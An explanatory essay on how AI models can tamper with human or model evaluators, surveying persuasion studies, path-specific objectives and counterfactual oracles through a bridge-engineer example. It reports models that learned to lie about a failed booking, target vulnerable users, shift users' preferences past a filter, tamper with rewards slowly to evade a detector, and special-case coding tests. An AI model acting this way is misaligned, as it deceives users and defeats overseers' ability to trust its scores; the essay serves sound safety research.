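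In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tracked when people changed their minds by asking about their beliefs after every message from the persuader, OpenAI's GPT-5, rather than only before and after the conversation. Participants' beliefs followed two patterns. In a group of 44, beliefs had moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100 by the end. In a group of 40, they had moved by about 44 points, after a large early shift and a partial return.

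If scores follow beliefs, a rating taken early in a conversation would reflect more of the shift in belief than one taken at the end. Moore and colleagues also cite earlier work in which effects lasted for weeks, long enough for the engineer to still hold a false belief when working on the next beam.

It is risky to infer from one persuasion test how well a model could influence its evaluators. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same 15 models. The rankings agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25 among the eight reliable tests, and seven models came first on at least one of the nine. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Part of the disagreement came from models that refused some tasks, so a low score may reflect unwillingness rather than inability. None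 of the tests involved persuading a person to give the model a better score.

### Simulated users who give a thumbs-up

Researchers can study the whole route from answer to score only if the evaluator's reaction trains the model. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an early experiment of this kind in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models that played the users. They updated the model on these ratings after each round of conversations.

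The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds of training. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users to act on desires such as taking drugs. When a flight booking failed, it claimed that it had succeeded. It played down the dangers of actions that users were considering, and it agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

Only some of this is evaluator-state tampering. The users in the therapy and politics settings already wanted encouragement or agreement, so the model could please them without changing them, which is closer to gaming. The false booking report is input tampering by the standard used for invented test results, because the user could not see the booking tool and relied on the model's account of it.

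The setting with risky actions is different because the user starts out undecided. The model's first message makes the simulated user more likely to take the risky action, the user then has a good experience, and later feedback improves. The change in the user therefore raises a later score (A₁→H₂→R₂). Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic because harmful actions always turn out well for the simulated user in the short term.

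In another version of the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues divided the users into a small minority who gave positive feedback when the model encouraged harmful behaviour and a majority who did not. Even when only 2% of users were in the vulnerable group, the model learned to identify them from their background information and to encourage harmful behaviour only with them. An average over all users would hardly reveal this. In the bridge case, a model could tailor its answer to the engineer's weaknesses only if it had some information about her. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually have no information about the paid annotators who rate them, which limits such targeting.

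The team tried to fix the problem by using GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations with harmful replies from the training data. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about the booking but learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to travel, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to catch this attempt to change users' preferences than it was to catch false evidence.

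The study measured changed scores, but language models gave those scores, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. When the team tried up to 10 steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow influence. The trained models were also small by current standards. The largest was a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

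### Model judges who change their verdicts

A model judge has no lasting state that an answer could change. But if the conversation continues after the verdict, the earlier messages stay in the judge's context and can affect its next decisions. That context acts as a temporary form of H.

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) tested whether later messages could change a verdict while the answers stayed the same. They took 100 pairs of answers from two public benchmarks and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini which answer in each pair was better. Repeating the question changed 2 of 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Other messages challenged the judge by expressing doubt, claiming that outside experts disagreed, or giving reasons in favour of one answer.

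In one test, the challenge always favoured the answer the judge had rejected. In the other, the researchers chose which answer to favour regardless of the verdict, so the challenge supported the judge's own choice about half the time.

| | Challenge always opposes the verdict | Favoured answer chosen independently |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts changed, all challenges | 49% | 19.4% |
| Verdicts changed, appeals to experts | 74% | 31.7% |
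| Agreement with human preferences, before → after appeals to experts | 67% → 48% | 63.7% → 60.5% |

In the second test, challenging the judges did not move their verdicts toward the favoured answer any more than a neutral request to reconsider did. They chose the favoured answer 49.4% of the time after a challenge and 51.3% after the neutral request. Dutta and Moharir calculate the net steering as −0.018. This result does not support the conclusion, suggested by the first column alone, that anyone who argues with the judge can win it over.

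The published figures imply that, in the second test, the judges reversed about 18% of the verdicts that the challenge opposed and about 21% of those it supported. The challenge seems to have prompted reversals regardless of which side it took. The 18% is far below the 49% in the first test, so the two tests probably differed in more than the choice of answer to favour.

Unsettling a judge can still make its verdicts worse. In the first test, where human preferences were available, 64% of reversals moved away from them. Wrong verdicts were somewhat more likely to change than correct ones (54% against 45%), but most verdicts had been correct, so more correct verdicts changed than wrong ones. The judges' stated confidence was not a useful warning, since it was between 70 and 100 out of 100 for every verdict.

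The effect was also partly reversible. In a sequence of challenges, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after an appeal to experts, and 18.6% after arguments based on evidence. People may respond differently to authority. In the conversations Moore and colleagues studied, messages that relied more on authority were associated with smaller changes in belief, although the analysis covered only 32 people.

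This experiment measured verdicts directly, but the answers themselves did not cause the changes. A model cannot send a second message if the judge reads its answer only once, so the result matters more for evaluations in which the model can dispute its score. If the engineer used GPT-4o as her judge and let the bridge model appeal a score of 4, the appeal might change the score without giving the judge any new information about the crack. But Dutta and Moharir provide no evidence that the model could reliably choose whether the score rose or fell.

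## Rewarding only the effect carried by permitted routes

Designers can put the scoring program out of the model's reach, but they can't remove the arrow E→H, because the engineer has to read the answer. They can still change the quantity they train on. Suppose the training program could compute the score the engineer would have given the same answer if reading it had not changed her standing state. A model trained on that score would gain nothing from praising her, even if the praise made her more generous.

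Nobody observes this number, so it needs a careful definition. Researchers in causal inference had a suitable one long before anyone applied it to AI.

### Direct and indirect effects

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, considers a drug that gives some patients headaches. These patients take aspirin, which may strengthen or weaken the drug. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and through aspirin, and an ordinary trial measures only the total effect.

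One way to isolate the direct effect is to give every patient the same dose of aspirin and compare those on the drug with those off it. Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect. The natural direct effect instead leaves each patient's aspirin at the level that patient would have taken without the drug:

NDE = E[Y(x, M(x₀))] − E[Y(x₀)]

Here Y is recovery, x means taking the drug, x₀ means not taking it, and M(x₀) is the patient's aspirin intake without the drug. The natural indirect effect does the reverse. It withholds the drug but gives each patient the aspirin they would have taken on it:

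NIE = E[Y(x₀, M(x))] − E[Y(x₀)]

Suppose a drug gives a patient headaches, the patient takes aspirin only for those headaches, and the drug works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because, without the headache, the patient takes no aspirin and the drug fails. The natural indirect effect is also zero because aspirin alone doesn't cure the patient. Yet the patient recovers on the drug. The effects along separate routes need not add up to the total effect unless the relationships are linear.

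Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that the swap in the definition of an instrumental control incentive measures a decision's natural indirect effect on utility through X. To remove the incentive, designers therefore need a training goal in which that effect is zero.

### Switching off an arrow

Pearl extends these definitions to any set of routes. Suppose the drug's manufacturer wants to know how well the drug would work if it no longer caused headaches. The manufacturer needs to switch off the arrow from the drug to headaches and leave the other causes of headaches in place. Setting every patient's headaches to zero would answer a different question, because it would also remove the headaches people get for other reasons.

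In a path-specific effect, each variable responds to the new action along the arrows that stay on. Along the arrows that are off, it receives the values it would have received under the reference action. For the engineer, we switch off E→H. If a is the answer under evaluation and a₀ is a default answer, her judgement becomes

J = f(E(a), H(a₀))

She judges what she sees after answer a, but in the state of mind she would have had after a₀. Her mood can still vary with her sleep or her workload.

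### Holding the delicate state at its default

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turn this effect into a training goal. They divide the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part, Z, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence.

They give several reasons why a reward may be hard to write. There may be no acceptable ranking of the possible states, as with people's political views, or designers may not trust themselves to describe one. A reward may be impossible to enforce if Z is the program that imposes it. The law may forbid a reward, such as one for moving a market price. Finally, designers may want to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without weighing the political consequences. The first two reasons cover most of the engineer's standing state, and the third covers the scoring program.

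The path-specific objective scores an action a by

U(a, Z(a₀)) − U(a₀)

where U is the total reward. The second term is the same for every a, so it doesn't affect which action is best. When later actions also matter, the calculation assumes a policy for them. No path in the resulting diagram leads from the action to Z, so a system that maximises this objective has no instrumental control incentive on Z. It has no reason to keep Z constant either, which distinguishes the method from penalties on any change to the environment.

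A small calculation with invented figures shows the difference. For simplicity, let the engineer's score be R = J + leniency, where J is her judgement without leniency. Neither the default answer nor a more thorough one causes leniency. A third answer adds praise to the default assessment.

| Answer | J | Leniency it causes | Ordinary score | Score with leniency at its default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
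| Default | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Thorough | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Flattering | 5 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

Under ordinary training, the flattering answer scores 9 and the thorough answer scores 8. With leniency at its default value of 0, the thorough answer scores 8 and the flattering answer scores 5. If the baseline in the policy-gradient update is the average of the three scores, ordinary training reinforces the flattering answer by 1.67 and the thorough one by only 0.67. Under the path-specific objective, the thorough answer gets +2 and each of the others gets −1.

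A fourth answer that is thorough and contains a little praise would score 8 for thoroughness plus 2 for the praise. Ordinary training would reward it more than any answer in the table. The path-specific objective gives it 8, the same as the thorough answer without praise. This objective removes the reward for flattery but does not penalise it, so a model that already flatters may continue to.

### Three ways to set the default

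The designers still have to decide what the default is and estimate the state it would have produced. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three methods.

| Method | Value given to the delicate state | In the bridge case |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | what it would have become if a trusted default policy had acted | her predicted leniency after a plain answer from an older, trusted model |
| State baseline | what a rule about its usual course predicts | her leniency at two o'clock, less the point she usually loses by four |
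| Fixed state | what it was before the action | her leniency just before she opened the answer |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled, but it requires a simulation good enough to predict how everything would have developed under another policy. The state baseline requires only knowledge of how the delicate state tends to change. The fixed state baseline requires a record of where the delicate state started, and is reasonable if little would have changed anyway. Over longer periods it risks reward lock-in, like any method that judges by initial preferences.

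When leniency is added to the score, the three methods may produce different numbers but the same ranking, because every answer to a question gets the same addition. The choice matters more when her state changes how she judges. Suppose that when alert she gives a sound answer an 8 and a padded one a 4, but when tired she gives them a 6 and a 7. A default that has her alert favours the sound answer, but one that has her tired favours the padded answer, in which case training would reward gaming even though no answer had influenced her state.

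Whichever method they use, the default value must not depend on anything the action affects. If the designers asked the engineer how generous she felt after reading the answer, and used her reply as the default, flattery would again increase the reward. The default also must not depend on the policy being trained, or the training method's usual convergence guarantees no longer apply.

Several earlier designs are special cases of this approach. The counterfactual reward function, which is the scoring rule that would have resulted from a harmless policy, uses a policy baseline and treats the rule as the delicate state. Decoupled approval also uses a policy baseline, drawing a second action from the same policy. Current-reward-function optimisation uses a fixed state, and so does the recommender that learns from a frozen model of its user's original preferences.

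### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues tested the objective in two simulations. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path always works but earns only 1, because the ice-cream has melted by then. The short path earns 10, but a person, whose position is the delicate state, is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river and then take the short path.

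To measure the harm, the researchers also calculated a return that subtracts 11 for barging. The agents never received this penalty.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary return | Return with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | takes the long path unless an accident clears the short one | 1.43 | 0.9 |

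The path-specific agent used the fixed-state method. It evaluated its plans as though the person would stay on the path, so barging could not give the short path any value. Its ordinary return was a tenth of the standard agent's, but the ordinary reward does not count the harm to the person.

In the last row, the agent sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the agent takes the short path, because its starting state now has the person in the river. The gap between the two returns implies that it barged in about one run in twenty. A model trained this way on the engineer's scores would likewise take advantage of a generous mood it had not tried to cause.

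A designer who knew to penalise barging could have done so directly, without a path-specific objective. Farquhar and colleagues chose the example to show how the mechanism works, and they intend the method for states where nobody can write such a penalty.

### A recommender that still changes its users

The second simulation, taken from work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, is closer to the engineer's case. A population of small neural networks recommends ten types of article to ten types of user. A network earns a reward of 1 for each click, and users who click become more likely to return. All users become slightly more interested in whatever type of article they are shown. The networks learn by gradient descent, and every ten steps, copies of the best networks replace the worst. Without intervention, the system gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes more predictable.

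The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a recommender may earn loyalty by good service but should not try to reshape tastes. They changed the score they used to choose which networks to copy. In the fixed-state version, they calculated the score as if users still had their original preferences. In the policy baseline, they used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. In the state baseline, they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step.

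Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did marginally better than the other two. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. An earlier remedy, which moves the networks between groups of users at every step, looked better at first because it slowed learning. Its accuracy later improved, and it ended up with more drift.

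None of the methods stopped the drift, and even completely random recommendations caused some. In this simulation, an accurate recommender shows people more of what they like, and seeing more of it makes them like it more, even when the incentive is removed.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at influencing it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut even if you use it as a mallet. In computing, a program that makes users type a command before it deletes their files protects the files from accidents but not from an attacker. Path-specific objectives suit systems with that kind of protection.

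One counterexample can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues know of no way to prove that a state is stable. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people already meet influences from many directions. They add that this could fail if the content a user finds most interesting also radicalises them. A recommender that aimed only to interest the user would then radicalise them as a side effect.

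The engineer's trust may be unstable in this way. If the model gives her good answers for a year, she has reason to trust it and may stop opening the inspection file. She would then be less likely to catch the next error, even though the model wrote no answer to make her stop and the path-specific objective gave it no incentive to do so.

The designers must also be able to separate the delicate state from everything else. This was easy in the recommender simulation because preferences and loyalty were separate variables in the program. A person's loyalty to a news site, however, may consist partly of a taste for what it publishes. Similarly, when the engineer types a single 9, the designers cannot tell from the number that 5 points are for the assessment and 4 are for the praise. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is hard to use partly because it is difficult to draw the graph and to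 observe psychological states. They add that what counts as delicate is an ethical decision. It is especially hard to decide whether the engineer's beliefs should count.

### One node on two routes

Pearl left open which path-specific effects researchers can calculate from experimental data. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) gave a condition on the diagram that settles this in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*.

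Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Everything except the headaches directly affects survival. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. The calculation then has to use pneumonia as it would be with AZT for its direct effect on survival, but as it would be without AZT for its effect on antibiotic use. Avin and colleagues call a node that must be used in both ways a recanting witness.

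More precisely, take an effect of X on Y along permitted routes. A node W other than X is a recanting witness if there is

- a permitted path from X to W,
- a permitted path from W to Y, and
- an excluded path from W to Y.

If there is such a node, experiments cannot identify the effect, even if researchers can intervene on every variable in the diagram. Otherwise, they can, provided that no hidden cause affects two variables. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

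In the bridge diagram, what she sees (E) is a recanting witness. The answer affects E through the permitted arrow A→E. From there, the route E→J→R is permitted, but E→H→J→R is excluded. To reward only the permitted effect, E would have to affect her judgement (J) as it would after answer a, and her standing state (H) as it would after the default answer.

More trials don't help, as an example adapted from their proof shows. Whether the engineer opens the inspection file partly determines what she sees. Suppose that in trials engineers open it two-thirds of the time after the default answer and one-third of the time after the flattering one. At least two situations fit these figures.

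| When she would open the file | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After either answer | never | 1/3 of cases |
| Only after the default answer | 2/3 of cases | 1/3 of cases |
| Only after the flattering answer | 1/3 of cases | never |
| After neither | never | 1/3 of cases |

Suppose also that opening the file makes her confident. She gives a 10 if she has opened the file or feels confident, and otherwise gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. The path-specific score of the flattering answer combines whether she would open the file after that answer with whether she would feel confident after the default. In situation 1, she would open the file after exactly one of the two answers, so the score is always 10. In situation 2, a third of the time she would not open it after either answer, so the average is about 8.3. A trial cannot distinguish these situations, because once an engineer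 has read one answer, we cannot observe what she would have done if she had read only the other.

Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but appear to state it backwards, writing that the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there is no such node. In the next sentence they give a node in their own diagram as an example, which makes sense only if the node's presence makes the effect unidentifiable. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) also gives the condition in its original direction. The slip does not affect their conclusion that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the effects they need.

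The problem is milder in linear models, where Avin and colleagues note that the effect can be identified despite the shared node. The earlier calculation, which simply added leniency, was similarly easy. The problem would also be milder if the engineer saw only the text of the answer, because designers would know exactly what she would see in both cases and would need only a natural direct effect. To calculate it, they would have to assume that her state after the default answer is statistically independent of how she would score the other answer in any given state. An unmeasured bad night's sleep could violate this assumption by affecting both. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) describes Pearl's method of identifying these effects as requiring stronger independence assumptions about counterfactuals, and no trial can check such assumptions directly.

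*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory that avoids nested hypotheticals and makes mediation questions testable in future randomised trials. Similarly, researchers could randomly add praise to some copies of an assessment and compare the scores to measure the effect of the praise. This would isolate the route through H only if the praise worked entirely by changing her state and the assessment itself did not change her state at all.

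In a simulation, designers can avoid the problem because they wrote the equations and can run the same case twice. For real people, they have to estimate. A poor estimate still removes the incentive to influence H, as long as the estimate does not depend on the answer. But it may favour the wrong answers, for example when the designers' default assumes that an alert engineer is tired.

### From small games to language models

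Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) later tested the method against deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, using two games with a signaller and a target. In the first, the signaller is strong 90% of the time and can defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. It earns slightly more on average by bluffing when weak, since always defending means it is never attacked and earns 2.9, while honestly retreating when weak earns it 2.8.

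During training, the researchers removed the signaller's influence on the target's decision. This left only the reward for a suitable action, and the signaller learned to be honest.

In the second game, the target bets on a number that only the signaller knows. The signaller earns something when the bet is right, but occasionally earns more if the target bets on a particular wrong number. All its reward comes through the target's decision, so removing that influence makes every policy equally good, and the signaller learns nothing, not even to report the number. Designers of the bridge evaluation would make the same mistake if they excluded E→J along with E→H, because the model could then gain nothing by informing the engineer.

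An alternative called shielding did learn the best honest policy in both games. It checks each candidate policy for deception and rejects any that fails. The games were tiny, so Sahbane and colleagues could check every possible situation, and they started from a policy they knew was safe. Neither would be easy with a language model.

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model on a path-specific objective that holds an evaluator's state at a default. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the most similar mathematics. It estimates how strongly earlier parts of a model's text affect later parts, then approximates the direct effect by subtracting the influence that passes through the reasoning in between. It can calculate these influences by taking derivatives because they all lie inside the model. The same calculation can't be done for the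 engineer. The reward models of Wang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues also use causal graphs, but they try to remove the influence of irrelevant features of the answer, not of changes in its reader.

Ordinary RLHF already uses part of this idea. Developers often train a reward model on human ratings and then freeze it, so that no answer can make it more lenient toward the next one. But people gave those ratings after reading the answers, which could already have made them lenient. If engineers gave the flattering answer a 9, the reward model learns to predict a 9, including the 4 points of leniency. To reward only the permitted route, developers would have to train it on a rating of 5, which no engineer gave.

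## Whether all influence through a reader's beliefs can be ruled out

To use a path-specific objective, designers have to estimate what the engineer would have thought after a different answer. They could avoid this estimate by adopting a stricter rule, which is to treat every change in her beliefs as tampering and prevent any such change from affecting the score.

### The case for a strict rule

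The engineer's beliefs about metal fatigue are a delicate state, like the political beliefs that Farquhar and colleagues use as an example. To reward only good changes to her beliefs, the designers would need a list of what she ought to believe about this beam. If they already had that list, they would have little need for the model.

Good persuasion is also hard to tell from bad by its form, since honest and misleading answers can both use examples, expert opinion and a firm conclusion. Designers could train a detector on known cases, but a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, saw this happen with a simpler kind of tampering. Their agent gathers apples in a simulated room where the distance between two blocks stores its reward, so it can change the reward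 by moving a block. They trained a neural network to detect this, and it caught all the tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But when they trained a new agent with a penalty for detected tampering, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without setting off the detector.

A capable system might search just as thoroughly for wording that persuades a reader. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider a system that can only answer questions. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it and that release earns the highest reward, so a system that maximises reward gives that answer. They do not try to show that such an answer exists, because nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people. Still, if some wording of an unsound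 answer would earn a 10 from this engineer, a strong enough search will find it. A rule that permits some belief changes has to withstand that search, which would gain the system nothing under a rule that permits none.

### Judging an answer means changing a belief

The engineer cannot judge an answer without forming a new belief about it. Suppose that before reading an answer, she gives it a 0.5 chance of being correct. After checking it against the file, she raises that to 0.9 for a sound answer and lowers it to 0.2 for an unsound one. The score is her final belief, the model gives the two answers equally often, and the baseline b is the average score.

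| | Sound answer | Unsound answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before reading | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Belief after checking | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| R − b, using the belief after checking | +0.35 | −0.35 | 0.7 |
| R − b, with belief frozen at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strict rule would deliberately hold the reader's belief fixed, so training would give the AI no information about an answer's merit. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about tampering that always replaces the feedback with a constant, which leaves the learner with no information about what people approve of.

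Freezing her belief at 0.7 instead of 0.5 would not help. If every answer receives the same amount c, its expected contribution to the policy-gradient update is

E[c ∇ log π(A)] = c ∇ Σ π(A) = c ∇ 1 = 0

because the probabilities of all the answers always add up to 1. Training can therefore learn only from differences between answers. If something other than belief still affects the score, the result is worse than no learning. An engineer who typed 0.5 plus a small bonus for tidy headings would train the model to write tidy headings.

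The same formula explains why a good mood that raises every score equally does no harm. Uesato and colleagues' guarantees rely on distortion being uniform in this way, and they name an exception, "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise their own feedback in particular. An answer that talks the engineer into believing it raises its own score in this way, as does an answer that convinces her because it is right. The 0.7 in the table consists entirely of such effects.

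This argument shows only that when a reader supplies the score, some changes to her beliefs must be treated as legitimate. It does not show that every change is legitimate, since an unsound answer with an invented test report might raise her confidence to 0.95 and score higher than the sound one. The strict rule could also still hold if the score came from something other than a reader.

### Scoring the answers nobody reads

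Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is the most careful attempt to rule out all influence through a reader's beliefs. An oracle here is a system that only answers questions.

1. Someone asks about a quantity y that an instrument or a public record will later reveal. The system gives an answer a, which goes into sealed storage.
2. A random draw decides, with a small probability ε, that an "erasure" occurs.
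3. After an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic program waits for the outcome, records y and gives the system the score S(y, a).
4. Without an erasure, the system receives 0 and the operators shut it down. Only then do they read the answer.

The designers choose a proper scoring rule for S, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected outcome. A common choice is −(y − a)². If the crack is equally likely to measure 92 or 96 millimetres in six months, an answer of 94 has an expected score of −4, while an answer of 92 has −8.

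The system's expected reward is ε × E[S(y, a) | erasure]. When an erasure occurs, nobody has seen the answer, so it cannot affect y. The best answer is E[y | erasure], the forecast for a world in which nobody reads the answer. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because the reward is 0 whenever people read it, whatever they do next.

A commenter in the forum discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* restates the goal as a natural direct effect, with the state of the world held as it would have been after an empty forecast. Designers can observe this state, unlike the engineer's mood after a different answer, because they create it whenever they erase a forecast.

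The design suits questions with a precise, recorded outcome, such as a share price in three months or the length of a crack. Several questions can share one erasure, with their scores added together. But the engineer loses every answer that an erasure covers. If ε is 1% and training needs 1,000 scored occasions, she has to ask on 100,000 occasions and lose the answers on 1,000 of them. Raising ε to 10% cuts the total to 10,000 occasions, but she still loses the answers on 1,000. She can't exempt urgent questions, because the scores would then not show how the system answers them. Armstrong and O'Rourke also forbid putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first system could anticipate this and forecast a world in which people read the second system's answer.

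Some commenters worry that a small ε would make learning extremely slow, and that all the zeros for answers people read would mislead the system. In policy-gradient training, the formula above implies that the zeros should cancel out on average, but they would add a lot of noise. Under the squared-error rule, a perfect forecast also earns 0. Another commenter suggests skipping the update whenever people read the answer, which avoids both problems.

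In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) explains that an erasure amounts to randomly picking an occasion for training after the system has answered. The correct answer then has to come from a source that the system's answer has not influenced, but that source can be a person. Dai links this to Paul Christiano's earlier proposal of counterfactual oversight, in which people label a random subset of cases. An expert who hasn't seen the model's answer could write her own assessment of the beam, and a program could score the model's answer by how close it is to hers.

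This would extend the method to questions without a measurable outcome, but the model would learn to match the expert even where she is wrong. A program can easily compare two numbers, but comparing two written assessments probably takes another language model, which the first model could manipulate through its answer.

People also disagree about whether the automatic scorer can be made secure. In a comment on Dai's post, Alex Turner objects that the scorer is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so making it hard to hack is the old problem of confining a dangerous system. Dai replies that a program that only measures the distance between a stored output and an independent label seems much harder to attack than ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano adds that gradient descent does not optimise for hacking the scorer. Dai nevertheless withdrew his original claim that reward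 hacking could not happen, because training might produce a system that tries to change the label. The design closes the route through the reader, but other protections are needed to close the route through the scoring program.

### Answers that ought to change the outcome

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design on 26 invented companies, using a small neural network to forecast each one's profit. If the forecast was erased, the company earned a fixed amount. Otherwise, investors and customers reacted to the forecast, and the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast, the network learned to forecast 6. When people read that forecast, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

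The network's error fell to zero on the erased occasions, but its published forecasts stayed wrong, and actual profits were 30% higher. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but nothing in the training favours that forecast.

Heitzig (2026) makes this a general objection in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*. Once someone reads an answer that assumes nobody will read it, that assumption is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer then describes a world in which nobody read it instead of the actual one. People consult such a system because they want it to inform them and so influence what they do.

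This makes the beam a hard case. Suppose the engineer closes the bridge whenever she has no assessment. Without traffic, the crack hardly grows, so the system learns to forecast cracks in closed bridges. But she wants to know what would happen if the bridge stayed open. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge the problem for medicine, where the question "will this medical treatment work" gets a useful answer only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. For the beam, the engineer would have to discard the assessment unread and keep the bridge open to traffic despite the crack.

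Warnings fit the design better. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies. A forecast that the crack will reach 150 millimetres if nobody reads the warning is useful because the engineer will read it and act. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so no real answers are lost. The system's model of the world then has to be good enough to replace the real erasures.

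Heitzig prefers to ask what will happen once someone has read the answer, but several answers may then come true. If a founder asks how likely her company is to succeed, an answer of 10% may discourage investors enough to be right, and an answer of 90% may encourage them enough to be right. A system that picks between these answers is deciding her future, and it could learn to pick whichever outcome suits it. Heitzig would remove the system's choice of answer but not its influence. The system reports a set of values, fixed in advance as the smallest set that exactly matches what would happen if readers acted on the whole set or any part of it. In the founder's case, if answers must be ranges, this gives 6% to 10.5%, provided investors treat a range like some number within it.

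The proposal is mathematical, and it relies on the system's own estimate of how people would react to every possible answer. It also applies to numbers and probability distributions, which leave less room for persuasion than a page of advice about a beam.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version of the strict approach that needs no erasures. The predictor would learn from a fixed dataset instead of human feedback, and the answers it gives in use would never feed back into its training. The dataset would record most texts as claims that somebody made, and would state as fact mainly direct measurements, proven statements and the results of computations. The paper proves that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors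 are, but it gives no algorithm for sorting claims from facts.

People would still read these predictions and change their minds. Even the strictest designs allow this influence, but they stop it from raising the system's score. They also give no credit for explaining well. A program that compares numbers would give a bare "94 millimetres" the same score as a page that helps the engineer understand why.

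### Checks that need no reader

For some tasks, a program can check the answer directly. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The score depends on the proof and the rules, and no path to it runs through J or H. A person who reads the proof cannot change the score, so nobody has to wait for an outcome or discard an answer.

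Influence through a reader's beliefs could be ruled out for part of the bridge assessment. A program could recalculate the stress in the beam from the load and the measured dimensions, and reject any answer with a different figure. But someone has to decide which formula suits a cracked beam, just as someone has to decide whether the formal statement in a proof matches the question people care about. If the engineer chooses the formula before she sees the answer, the AI can't use the answer to manipulate her choice or to correct it. A program also can't determine how much risk is acceptable for six months of traffic.

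Automatic checks also leave other routes to the score open. The coding models that wrote special cases for the tests, or returned an object that made every comparison come out true, did not have to persuade anyone.

### Allowing changes in judgement but not in standing beliefs

One compromise is a path-specific objective that holds the engineer's standing state, H, at its default but lets her judgement, J, change. Her belief about the assessment could move from 0.5 to 0.9, but the model would gain nothing by changing her general beliefs about steel. Good and bad answers can still get different scores, which avoids the frozen-belief problem.

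An answer can teach her something. The inspection file includes images from a magnetic-particle test, in which iron powder gathers along cracks in magnetised steel and marks parts of the cracks too fine to see in a photograph. She has never learned to read such images. The table compares three answers, with invented figures for how strongly she believes each one is correct.

| Answer | H free to change | H frozen |
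|---|---|---|
| Sound, supported by the table of measurements | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, with a valid lesson in reading the images, which confirm it | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Unsound, with a false rule that cracks stop growing at 100 millimetres | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Freezing H has the advantage of blocking the false rule, but it also removes all credit for the lesson, so a model under any pressure to be brief would leave the lesson out.

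So far the compromise has only made answers somewhat less useful, but it does more damage when the lesson changes the conclusion. Suppose the inspectors measured only the 90 millimetres of the crack they could see, and the images show that it is 130 millimetres long. An engineer who learns from an answer that gives the true length and explains the images might score it 0.9. With H frozen, she cannot read the images and trusts the table, so she might give that answer 0.2 and an answer that repeats the inspectors' mistake 0.9. Training would then favour the wrong length, even though nobody had manipulated her.

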